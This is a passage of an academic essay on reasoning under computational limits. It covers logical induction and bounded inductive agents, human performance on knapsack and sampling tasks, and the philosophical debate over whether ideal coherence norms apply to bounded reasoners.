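Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, sets requirements for how a person reasons over time. He combines Hacking's proposal with Harman's view that people only have to draw conclusions that interest them or should interest them. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, Kelly knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one. She ought to care whether she is in danger, so she must conclude that she is. She has no such duty to work out a remote theorem, and without a proof she isn't in a position to know it.

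One of Dogramaci's rules covers a detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, but not both. If the detective considers the two possibilities, they must revise their probabilities to add up to 1. The rules are basic, so they don't follow from a short list of axioms, and Dogramaci regards his list of rules as unfinished. He also offers no analysis of being "in a position to know", and finds it hard to state when a given degree of confidence would be wrong.

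None of these proposals explains why 1/10 is a better probability for the 7 than 9/10. An agent that gave 9/10 to the 7 and divided the rest among the other digits would satisfy Hacking's rules and Dogramaci's rule about the detective. Garrabrant and colleagues note more generally that relaxing coherence until someone finds a proof doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before then.

### Setting prices for statements

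Their own answer, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 0.10. A slow process also publishes theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

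Traders are programs that read the prices each day and choose what to buy and sell. A trader may run for longer each day, but its running time on day n can grow no faster than a fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of one day's trades.

| Statement | Price | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | Buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | Sell 3 shares |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | Sell 1 share |

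Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trader spends $3.60 and receives $1.13, so the trades cost a net $2.47. The four shares in 1 + 1 = 2 are worth $4. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on the share it sold and makes 53 cents overall. If the conjecture is false, the trader makes $1.53.

If shares paid out only when someone proved the statement, their prices would measure provability, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out. Shares in a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute would then be worthless, and so would shares in its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a trader buys ten shares in each of two statements, at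 20 and 30 cents a share, for $5 in total. Once it is published as a theorem that at least one of the statements is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either statement.

A trader exploits the market if these valuations of its total position never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. In a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues describe such a trader roughly as one with finite tolerance for risk and unbounded profits. For example, if the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day. It risks only a limited amount until the theorem appears, and after that it gains 50 cents every day. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. The ideal agent, by contrast, has to be safe from every bookmaker, including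 those with unlimited time to calculate.

Setting the prices is hard because the trades depend on them. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the traders into a single large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this large trader would neither buy nor sell.

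### What the market learns

Several results follow from the condition that no efficient trader can profit without limit.

- Every price settles down. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high, earning at least 20 cents each time.
- The limits of the prices are coherent. If a theorem's price stayed near 90 cents, for instance, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day.
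- The reasoner learns patterns before it can verify them. Take a program that prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input but takes longer and longer to do so, and suppose that no general proof of this exists. The statement "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but slow to check. On day n, the price of the nth statement still approaches $1, however long the check would take. If the price kept dropping below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the program to finish, and repeat.
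- If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price on day n of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If it stayed near 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each day and gain 5 cents on average.

The last result gives a reason for assigning a probability of 1/10, which the philosophers' proposals did not. A reasoner who keeps setting a different price loses money to someone with no special knowledge of π. The reasoner described in that result also predicts sequences of observations at least as well, in the limit, as Solomonoff's prior.

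A program can compute each day's prices, but the earlier proof rules out any program that computes their limits. The reasoner might therefore be badly wrong on any given day without warning, as with other probabilities that are computable only in the limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as computable but impractical, because it uses its resources inefficiently and they have only poor bounds on how fast it learns. Any logical inductor has to be slower than the traders it resists. If its running time on day n grew no faster than a fixed power of n, a trader could calculate each day's prices for itself, including the price of "on day n, the price of this statement is below 50 cents". The trader would buy a share if the statement was true and sell one if it was false, gaining at least 50 cents each time. It could profit without limit by waiting for a proof to settle each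 bet before making the next. A reasoner can be faster if the traders are limited to less computing time, but it then misses more patterns.

The guarantees also apply only in the long run. We could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first billion days with random ones, and it would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a billion days. So under the theory, ticket prices converge to 10 cents, but today's ticket could still be priced at 90 cents.

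### Learning to choose well

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't decide what to do, or even what to think about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead. In each round, an agent picks one option from a finite set and estimates the reward it will get. It then learns that option's reward, but never learns what rewards the other options would have given.

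Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known payoff x between 0 and 1 or a payoff equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of π. If the agent can't predict these digits, it should take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the known payoff when x is above 0.5.

The theory compares the agent with hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions.

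- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendations in some rounds. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x. It always keeps this promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate is at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Its tests yield an average reward of 0.5, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for 0.499 and every other promise below 0.5. In the limit, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least the larger of 0.5 and x. Since its rewards must keep up with its estimates,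 it must choose correctly in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

The agent can reject a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.9, because each test falls short by 0.4 on average.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the money it has. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, whose total grows without limit over time, so one that lost money through bad luck early on can bid again.

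This takes little longer than running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis can take up to about g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q grows without limit but can do so as slowly as we like. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no such agent can run in only g(t) steps.

Learning may take far longer than these running times suggest. In their example of an allowance, hypothesis number i receives 1/(t × i²) in round t. Suppose the known amount is always 0.40 and the hypothesis that recommends the digit is tenth on the list. That hypothesis would need about 10^17 rounds to save enough to outbid the one that recommends the known amount. A larger allowance would speed this up, but the agent's estimates could then stay too high for longer.

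The agent doesn't need coherent probabilities at any time, since each round it makes only one estimate, for the option it picks. The betting argument for coherence still partly applies. If an easily identified option always pays at least a certain amount, the agent earns at least that much on average in the long run, so nobody can keep taking money from an agent that is free to decline the bets. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would also produce coherence like that of a logical inductor.

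Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that expected utility can break down when the options' payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. Suppose the first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew in advance which option it would pick would always prefer the other one, which is a contradiction. Their agent finds that the second option pays nothing whenever it picks it, and learns to take the 0.5. Their theory still doesn't set odds for a single bet on Goldbach's conjecture. They think no theory could, and they ask only that an agent learn to choose well over a series of decisions.

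### General statements

Anyone can check a single case of Goldbach's conjecture. It seems reasonable that a reasoner who checks case after case without finding an exception should approach certainty that there isn't one. The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a requirement of this kind in 1964. Garrabrant and colleagues report a 2013 proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable reasoner can meet this requirement for all such statements if its probabilities are also coherent in a weak sense in the limit and it never becomes certain that a statement is false unless the axioms refute it.

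A self-referring statement, S, shows why these requirements conflict:

For every whole number k above 0, there is a day after day k on which the reasoner's probability for S is below 1/k.

Suppose S is false. Then for some k, the reasoner's probability for S is at least 1/k on every day after day k. The reasoner can check each case of this true general statement by running its own program, so by Gaifman's requirement its probability for the statement approaches 1. But the statement implies that S is false, so by coherence the probability of S must approach 0. This contradicts the fact that it stays at 1/k or higher.

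So S is true, and the reasoner's probability for it keeps falling below every positive number. Since the probability converges, its limit is 0. In the limit, the reasoner is certain that S is false, even though sound axioms can never refute a true statement.

Logical inductors avoid the conflict by not meeting Gaifman's requirement. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms can't prove it, the probability a logical inductor assigns to it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, no matter how many cases the inductor checks. This seems a small loss, because checking finitely many cases can't rule out an exception.

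### Trusting a speaker completely

A similar conflict arises when an agent learns from someone who chooses what to report. If a friend mentions only the coin tosses that land heads, a listener who hears about ten heads learns little about the coin. To update correctly, the listener needs a probability that the speaker would make each possible remark, as well as a probability that the remark is true.

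Demski argues that a computable listener with minimally consistent beliefs and a rich enough range of hypotheses about the speaker can't be fully confident that the speaker is honest. He labels this claim "theorem or conjecture", so it is less firmly established than his result with Sawin.

Suppose the speaker's first remark might be "program k never stops", for any number k. If program k does stop, a finite calculation refutes the remark, so a listener who gives refutable statements probability 0 and fully trusts the speaker must give probability 0 to hearing it. If program k never stops, the remark is true, and a listener with a rich range of hypotheses gives positive probability to hearing it.

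We could then run program k while computing the listener's probability for the remark more and more accurately. Either the program would stop, or we would eventually find that the probability was above 0, which would mean the program never stops. This would solve the halting problem, so no computable listener can meet all these conditions.

Complete trust is the easiest condition to relax. A listener who thinks the speaker has a one-in-a-million chance of being dishonest can give every remark a positive probability, whether or not the program stops.

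## How people judge and choose when exact calculation is out of reach

People's judgements under uncertainty often come close to those of an ideal Bayesian agent. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as how long someone would live. According to Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, the study reported that the predictions were optimal, given accurate priors. In *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), people judged which of two sources had produced a sample. On average, their decisions were 96% as efficient as an ideal agent's, although a statistical test firmly rejected full efficiency.

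These results are puzzling if people get their answers by doing the calculations in the models, since exact Bayesian inference is intractable in general. They are less puzzling partly because many of the problems are small. When there are only two possible sources, the ideal calculation takes one line. It is less clear what people do when there are too many possibilities to go through.

### Packing a knapsack

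In a knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to find the most valuable set of items whose total weight is within a limit. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, use an example with ten items and a limit of 265.

| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 21 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 141 | 97 | 1.45 |
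| 3 | 46 | 32 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 30 | 21 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 74 | 52 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 105 | 75 | 1.40 |
| 7 | 119 | 86 | 1.38 |
| 8 | 160 | 116 | 1.38 |
| 9 | 59 | 43 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 71 | 54 | 1.31 |

The greedy algorithm adds items in order of value per unit of weight until nothing more fits. Here it picks items 1 to 5, which are worth 322. This leaves 42 units of weight unused, and the lightest remaining item weighs 43. The best set is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. Items 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8 also weigh exactly 265 and are worth 372, more than 99% of the maximum, but they share only item 8 with the best set.

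Ten items form 2^10 = 1,024 sets, and each further item doubles that number. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but we can sometimes rule out many sets at once. Suppose we have found the set worth 375 and want to know whether any set without item 2 is better. Without item 2, the greedy algorithm starts with items 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which are worth 286 and leave 64 units of space. No remaining item is worth more than about 1.384 per unit, so filling that space can add at most 88.6. The total is then at most 374.6, so we can dismiss all 512 sets that leave out item 2. Algorithms that search this way are called branch-and-bound algorithms.

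### Two objections to Savage's theory

Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Bossaerts and colleagues object that maximising expected utility is intractable in most situations. One of the axioms requires the agent to be able to rank all its options, but a shopper choosing among just ten goods has 1,024 possible baskets, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 products.

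For ten goods, comparing every pair of baskets takes 523,776 comparisons. The paper says up to 102,247,563, but that is the number of ways to rank ten things when ties are allowed. Ranking doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, though. In the knapsack problem, anyone can compare two sets by adding up their values, but finding the best set is hard. Bossaerts and colleagues argue that many economic decisions resemble the knapsack problem or contain it.

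Defenders of Savage often reply that people only have to choose as if they had done the calculation. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that someone whose choices always matched the ideal would have solved the problem by some method, so the problem couldn't be intractable. This argument doesn't rule out ideal choices in familiar situations. Bossaerts and colleagues accept that little is known about how hard everyday cases are, though many of the real cases researchers have studied were complex.

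Their second objection is that random sampling combined with Bayes' rule is a poor way to reduce uncertainty that comes from complexity. They compare two investors. The first must choose among ten securities, each equally likely to pay $1 or nothing. In each of 30 periods, she gets one signal per security, and each signal is right 70% of the time. A positive signal multiplies the odds that the security will pay by 7/3, and a negative one divides them by 7/3. A security that will pay should produce about 21 positive signals and 9 negative ones, which raises the odds to (7/3)^12, or about 26,000 to one.

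The second investor also faces ten securities, but each one pays $1 if the matching item in the table belongs to the best set. She repeatedly fills the knapsack at random. After each attempt, she becomes more confident in the items that belong to the best set found so far and less confident in the others. After 30 attempts, her beliefs still fluctuate, and she can't tell which securities will pay.

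There are 82 full knapsacks, meaning sets to which no further item can be added. If each is equally likely to come up, the chance of having found the best one after 30 attempts is

1 − (81/82)^30 ≈ 0.31

and it takes 245 attempts to raise this to 95%. (The paper gives about 5% and about 400 attempts, but those numbers don't follow from a chance of 1 in 82.) The investor would do better to list all 82.

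The example seems to be a stronger objection to trial and error than to Bayes' rule. The second investor treats each attempt as new evidence about each item, which ignores most of what she knows. If she conditionalised on everything she had seen, then after finding a set worth 362 she would rule out every set she had already found to be worth less, and she would have no reason to try the same set twice. But Bayes' rule wouldn't help her notice that the best set must include item 2. That follows from the numbers in the table, so an ideal agent would have known it from the start, just as it would know a distant digit of π.

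### How well people do

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave twenty people aged 18 to 30 eight knapsack problems, each with ten to twelve items. Participants clicked on items to add or remove them, and the screen showed the total value and weight. They had two attempts of up to four minutes at each problem and earned more the closer they came to the maximum value.

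Participants found the best set in 37.4% of attempts, with success rates ranging from 74.4% on the easiest problem to 2.7% on the hardest. To explain the difference, Murawski and Bossaerts measured a problem's difficulty by how many correct items must already be in the knapsack before the greedy algorithm can complete the best set. A problem has difficulty 0 if the greedy algorithm solves it starting from an empty knapsack. The ten-item example has difficulty 3, because even with items 2 and 8 already in the knapsack, the greedy algorithm adds items 1 and 4 instead of item 5.

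According to Bossaerts and colleagues, the success rate fell from about 77% at difficulty 0 to about 7% at difficulty 4. The 77% figure is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which no problem had a success rate above 74.4%. In an earlier study, 124 people given the same problems also did worse on the harder ones. In *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023), forty people solved 50.3% of knapsack problems correctly, and they too solved fewer as difficulty rose. In *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, two monkeys also found less valuable solutions to more complex knapsack problems.

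People came much closer to the maximum value than you would expect from these success rates. In the 2016 experiment, their sets were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, whereas a random full knapsack would have been worth 85.3%. They even got slightly closer to the maximum on the problems they solved less often. Bossaerts and colleagues point out that the knapsack problem is easier to approximate than to solve exactly, unlike many other problems. Fast methods can get within any chosen percentage of the maximum value.

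Participants didn't search at random. On average they tried 14 different sets per attempt, and the problems had an average of 1,381 full knapsacks, so random search would have found the best set only about 10% of the time. They tended to start with the items that had the highest value per unit of weight, as the greedy algorithm does, and then look for improvements by swapping items. But they rarely removed an item they had added early, even if it wasn't in the best set. Among those who found the best set on their first attempt, 31.2% failed to find it on the second, which suggests that most of them hadn't realised it was the best. To know it was the best, they would have needed an argument like the one about item 2.

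People can put in more effort and still choose no better if their search becomes less systematic. Bowman and colleagues gave participants a placebo or one of three stimulant drugs that people sometimes take to improve concentration. On the drugs, people generally spent longer on each problem and moved items more often. Their chance of finding the best set didn't change significantly, but the average value of their sets fell slightly, and the first full knapsack they tried was more random.

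In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (2022), Franco, Doroc and colleagues tested whether this pattern extends to other problems, using 47 participants. One group decided whether logical formulas with five propositions could be made true, which they did by turning switches on and off to try to light a row of bulbs. The other group decided whether a route through 20 cities could stay within a given length. People were right 87% of the time about the formulas and 85% about the routes, compared with 50% for guessing.

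In both tasks, as in earlier data on knapsack problems with six items, people did worst near the point where half of randomly generated problems have a solution, which is also where computer algorithms need the most time. Franco and colleagues take the results on problems with no solution as further evidence against random search. Someone trying combinations at random would probably run out of time before checking them all, so they should search for about equally long on every such problem. But how long people searched depended on how close the problem came to having a solution, which suggests that they used logic to rule out whole groups of combinations.

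These experiments are good evidence that what makes a problem hard for a computer also makes it hard for a person. They are weaker evidence about NP-hardness, which concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem. A formula with five propositions has only 32 states, which a computer can check instantly. People found some of these problems difficult because of limits on their memory, attention and arithmetic, even though the problems were too small for that growth to matter.

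### Deciding from a few samples

Knapsack problems don't involve chance, so a clever search is enough. Many psychologists think people judge uncertain events by sampling. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes evidence that people often decide from one or a few samples from the posterior distribution, which is the set of probabilities updated on what they have observed. In 2016 Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater argued that the brain could work this way without representing any probabilities. For example, a fruit grower might imagine one night like tonight and cover the trees if the imagined night has frost.

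Suppose that, given the evidence, hypothesis A has a probability of 0.7 and hypothesis B has a probability of 0.3. An ideal agent always chooses A and is right 70% of the time. An agent that draws one sample chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, so it is right with probability

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If it draws several samples and goes with the majority, it does better, but only gradually.

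| Samples per decision | Share of decisions that are right |
|---|---|
| None (a guess) | 50% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 63% |
| Ideal agent | 70% |

Drawing a single sample may be the best choice if samples take time. If carrying out each decision takes as long as drawing ten samples, an agent makes more correct decisions per hour by drawing one sample than by guessing or drawing three. This helps explain the mismatch that *One and Done?* describes, in which people seem to use far fewer samples than they would need to approximate the probabilities.

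The sampling account predicts that people will sometimes choose the less probable hypothesis, about as often as it is true. Davis reports this pattern in many experiments in *Rational representations of uncertainty*. Answers vary widely between people and for the same person, whereas an ideal agent would give the same answer every time. The overall distribution of people's answers tends to match the posterior.

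*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) compared people's judgements with Bayesian inference in small models built for each situation. In three experiments, the models often reproduced both the average and the spread of people's answers. They matched the participants about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. But the comparison pooled many people's responses, so the match doesn't establish that any one person was sampling.

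Sampling also predicts errors in people's estimates of probability. An agent that draws two samples and sees an event in both of them shouldn't conclude that the event is certain. *Noise in Cognition* argues that a sensible correction for small samples moves estimates away from 0 and 1. One such correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (k + 1)/(n + 2) when an event occurs in k of n samples. If the event has probability p, the average estimate is then

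(np + 1)/(n + 2)

With four samples, an event A with a probability of 0.05 gets an average estimate of 0.20. If the more complicated event "A and B" has a probability of 0.04, and the agent has time for only two samples, the average estimate is 0.27. On average, the agent therefore judges "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, which is incoherent. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. *The samplr package*, which describes software for building sampling models, lists it among the systematic errors that experiments have found in people's judgements.

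### Whether sampling avoids the hard calculation

Drawing a sample from the posterior may also be hard. For example, in a network built from a logical formula, any sample in which the output is true is a solution to the formula, so a method that could always draw such a sample quickly would solve satisfiability quickly.

Davis criticises models that assume each sample takes a fixed amount of computation, because drawing independent, unbiased samples from a posterior often takes as much computation as working out the posterior exactly. Other models avoid this assumption by specifying a particular sampling algorithm, but their conclusions apply only if people use an algorithm with the same properties.

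A 2011 paper by Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij raises the broader objection. As Davis reports it, many common inference problems are intractable even if we accept an approximate answer of any fixed accuracy. So saying that people approximate Bayesian inference isn't enough to explain how they manage it. The explanation also needs some restriction on the problems people face, or on how they represent them, that makes the approximation feasible.

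One reply is that cognitive scientists should identify these restrictions. They can use a branch of complexity theory that measures how the amount of computation grows with particular features of a problem, not just its size. Treewidth is one such feature, since exact inference is feasible even in a very large network if the treewidth is small.

Davis describes a result showing that a common type of Bayesian inference becomes tractable if both the number of unobserved variables and the uncertainty of their most probable combination of values stay within fixed limits. A proposed restriction like this can be tested, because people should do badly or switch to another method when a problem goes beyond it.

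*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* suggests another restriction, that people reason only about a few variables that seem relevant to the question. This resembles Greco's proposal to start from a small set of possibilities. Exact inference in the small model may be easy, but the agent still has to choose the variables. The paper's experiments show that a program can choose variables that lead to humanlike answers, but they don't show how people choose them or that it takes people little effort.

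### When approximation costs more than another method

Many researchers who study bounded reasoners first work out the ideal solution and then look for an efficient way to approximate it. Davis argues that this approach overlooks other strategies that may require less computation. In his example, an observer watches a shopper walk through a mall and tries to predict the shopper's next step.

The observer could assume that the shopper has a shopping list and work out which lists would explain the route so far. If the list has three items and each could be any of ten products, an exact calculation has to consider 10^3 = 1,000 lists. The observer could instead use rejection sampling, simulating walks from random lists until one matches what the shopper did. If the observer has seen six steps and that route had a probability of 1/729, it takes 729 simulated walks, on average, to get a match.

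| Items on the list | Lists to consider for an exact answer | Random choices for one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | about 7,300 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | about 9,500 |

With three items, sampling takes more steps than the exact calculation and yields only one guess, but with six it takes far fewer steps. If the shopper did something that had a probability of one in 100,000, though, even a single sample would take over a million random choices, while the exact calculation would take no longer than before.

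A third observer could ignore the shopper's goals, memorise what usually follows each route, and predict the next step by looking it up. This takes a lot of memory and experience. If the shopper can go in any of four directions at each step, there are 4^6 = 4,096 possible six-step routes, and the observer needs an entry for each one. The entries are also useless in another building, whereas an observer who has learned that the shopper likes hamburgers can use that knowledge anywhere. In a small, familiar shop, memorising may still be the best strategy.

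Davis proposes that a theory of bounded reasoning should cover both how the agent represents a problem and which algorithm it uses, and should subtract a penalty for computation from the reward. He also cites work by Thomas Icard in which simple non-Bayesian methods do better than approximate Bayesian inference with the same resources.

Finding the best combination is itself difficult. Bossaerts and colleagues raise this objection to theories in which the brain allocates its effort optimally, many of which assume that the brain solves highly complex optimisation problems. Davis accepts that nobody could work out the best strategy separately for every task, and suggests that people build up a store of representations they can adapt. That seems more plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the strategy they use is the best one available.

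### Different methods, the same answers

Even a model that fits people's judgements perfectly may be wrong about how they reach them. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* describes a rival to the sampling account in which people have coherent probabilities but random noise distorts the judgements they report. In a simple version, a person estimates a probability by recalling cases and misreads each one with probability d, so that an occurrence counts as a non-occurrence or the reverse. The average estimate is then

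(1 − 2d)p + d

If d is 1/6, this gives (2/3)p + 1/6, the same as the average estimate of an agent that draws four samples and applies Laplace's rule. If d is 1/4, it gives the same average as two samples. The noise model can therefore explain the conjunction fallacy if people misread complicated events more often, and the sampling model can explain it if people draw fewer samples for them. We can't tell from average judgements which explanation is correct. Another group of models uses the mathematics of quantum theory to reproduce many of the same errors.

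Averages can also hide differences between people. Mozer and colleagues point out that the near-optimal predictions in the 2006 study were averages over many individuals. They built a simple alternative to the Bayesian model in which each individual knows only a sample of cases. If 70 people out of 100 choose A, all 100 may have drawn one sample each from a posterior that gives A a probability of 0.7, or 70 may be certain of A and 30 certain of B. In the knapsack experiment, each participant looked at only 3.6% of the possible sets on average, but the twenty together covered 42.1%, so they didn't all follow the same search path.

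Asking the same person twice would help, because someone who is certain should repeat the answer, while someone who draws a new sample from a 70/30 posterior each time should repeat it only 58% of the time. But this wouldn't distinguish sampling from noise, since both make answers vary. Giving people more time might be a better test. If they use it to draw more samples, their average estimates should move closer to the correct probabilities, whereas the noise model by itself doesn't predict this.

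## Should a bounded reasoner be judged by the ideal?

An agent that judges probabilities from a few samples will sometimes be incoherent. But if more samples would have cost the agent more than they were worth, it seems harsh to call it irrational. One argument for excusing it uses the principle that "ought" implies "can":

1. Rationality demands of an agent only what the agent can do.
2. No bounded reasoner can be fully coherent.
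3. Therefore, rationality doesn't demand full coherence from any bounded reasoner.

### Inability and cost

Taken literally, the second premise is false, because the fruit grower with two propositions can easily be coherent, and so can someone who is certain of a single state. The premise has to be limited to reasoners who are uncertain about many connected propositions.

Even for them, "cannot" covers different cases. No program can be coherent about all of arithmetic, however long it runs. With 300 connected propositions, a program could eventually find every probability, but in the worst case it would probably take longer than any reasoner has. In many everyday cases, the reasoner could do the calculation but has better uses for the time. Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (2024), compares these limits with physical ones. We can't require anyone to lift a five-ton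 boulder. It may also be irrational to walk from Oxford to London instead of taking the train, but only because walking takes so much time and energy. The argument above applies only to things the reasoner is unable to do, like lifting the boulder. To excuse a reasoner who skips a laborious calculation, we need the further claim that wasting effort is irrational.

A reasoner can repair any single clash that someone points out, such as the three probabilities of 0.8 about Ann, Ben and Carl, but it can't find and repair every clash. If rationality makes a separate demand for each clash, the reasoner can meet any one of these demands, so the principle doesn't clearly excuse any particular failure. Similarly, a clerk might be able to answer any one letter in a pile but not all of them. We would forgive the clerk for leaving some unanswered, but we might still ask why the clerk didn't answer the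 urgent ones.

The first premise excuses too much if it covers every kind of inability. Some people can't stop believing they drive better than almost everyone else, and most of us would still call that belief irrational. Other standards don't depend on ability. A child's sum is wrong even if the child couldn't have done better. A defender of the ideal can treat coherence as a standard of this kind, which measures how good a set of beliefs is without blaming anyone for falling short.

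As Lopez-Wild notes, the principle shows only that an agent has no obligation to do the impossible, not that it must avoid it. Coherence could still be worth approaching.

### Which limits count

In a 2022 paper in *Mind*, the philosopher Jennifer Carr defended ideal epistemology, which studies rational belief without regard to human cognitive limits. She accepts that in ideal epistemology "ought" doesn't imply "can". On her account, ideal and non-ideal judgements use the same ranking of belief states but differ in which states count as available. She thinks there is no uniquely correct way to decide which states are available to a limited reasoner.

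One of her objections is that standards fitted to our limits are conventional. She calls a regularity conventional if it helps people coordinate and a different one would have worked equally well had everyone adopted it, like driving on the left. She discusses Dogramaci's theory that people call each other rational or irrational so that everyone will use the same reliable rules and can trust what others tell them. Many sets of rules would be equally reliable, so a community's choice among them is arbitrary.

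Carr also objects that these standards depend on context in a way that nothing settles. Philosophers who study limited reasoners usually allow for limited memory, slow processing and limited computing power, but not for implicit bias, unreliable rules of thumb, delusional reasoning or overconfidence in one's own driving ability. Yet these are all facts about how human minds work, and Carr argues that any line between the two groups is arbitrary.

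Thorstad answers the first objection by arguing that a theory of bounded rationality doesn't need conventions. A theorist can take any measure of success, such as the accuracy of the agent's own beliefs, and ask which available methods do best by it.

Thorstad replies to the second objection by appealing to cognitive architecture, a term from cognitive science for the features of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. The capacity of a person's working memory is part of the architecture, while its current contents are not. An agent can't change its architecture at the moment of choice, so he argues that we should hold the architecture fixed when we assess the agent. This sorts Carr's examples correctly. Processing speed belongs to the architecture, but an unreliable rule of thumb is only one of several methods the architecture can run, and an inflated opinion of one's driving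 results from using a bad method. He doesn't claim that the boundary is perfectly sharp, but most philosophers also accept a distinction between culpable and innocent ignorance without agreeing on where it lies.

Permanent defects are harder for this proposal to handle. Suppose a brain injury leaves someone permanently unable to give up a delusion. The defect is as stable as the size of their working memory, so it seems to be part of their architecture. But Carr lists delusional reasoning among the limits that do not warrant an allowance. Thorstad could say that this person is ill, not irrational. He would then be using the theory to revise our ordinary judgements, which would give Carr less reason to accept that it merely explains them.

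*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026), a more recent reply to Carr, questions whether idealised epistemology is enough to give us robust norms. It argues that we also need to study non-ideal agents, to check whether the central results of idealised epistemology hold in other settings.

### Keeping only computability

Lopez-Wild thinks Thorstad makes a good case, but points out that the resulting standard still varies from person to person, because whether an agent's beliefs should obey the probability axioms depends on the agent's abilities. He proposes ignoring limits on time and memory and requiring only that some program could do the calculation. This limit is the same for every agent. His theorem about countable additivity is one application of it.

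A standard that leaves out time also leaves out every problem of feasibility. An agent with unlimited time and memory can fill in a table for 2^300 states, so under this standard nobody is excused for failing to fill it in. The standard also makes no allowance for the investor who can't work out the likelihood of a report, because a program could eventually check all the random strings.

This objection doesn't refute Lopez-Wild's principle that nobody is obliged to do what no program can do. But he also argues that bounded agents should be coherent, and therefore that their probabilities should be countably additive. If inability excuses an agent from uncomputable tasks, it should presumably also excuse the agent from a calculation that would take longer than the age of the universe. And no program can be coherent in arithmetic, so by his own principle coherence isn't a norm there. Computability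 therefore seems more useful for ruling out norms than for establishing them.

A fair complaint against the ideal standard is that everyone is irrational by that standard, the careful planner as much as someone who makes life decisions by horoscope. This complaint applies only if coherence is all or nothing. A standard that measured how far each person was from coherence might distinguish the two.

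### Judging programs instead of beliefs

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to build systems that advise doctors. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz divided the value of a calculation into the benefit of a better-informed decision and the drawbacks of the calculation itself, such as delay. Suppose an exact analysis finds the right treatment 95% of the time but takes 20 minutes, while a rule of thumb finds it 90% of the time in one minute. If each minute of delay lowers the patient's chance of recovery by half a percentage point, and only the right treatment works, the patient's chance of recovery is 85% with the exact analysis and 89.5% with the rule of thumb. Horvitz remarked that time pressure could make even strict Bayesians prefer heuristics.

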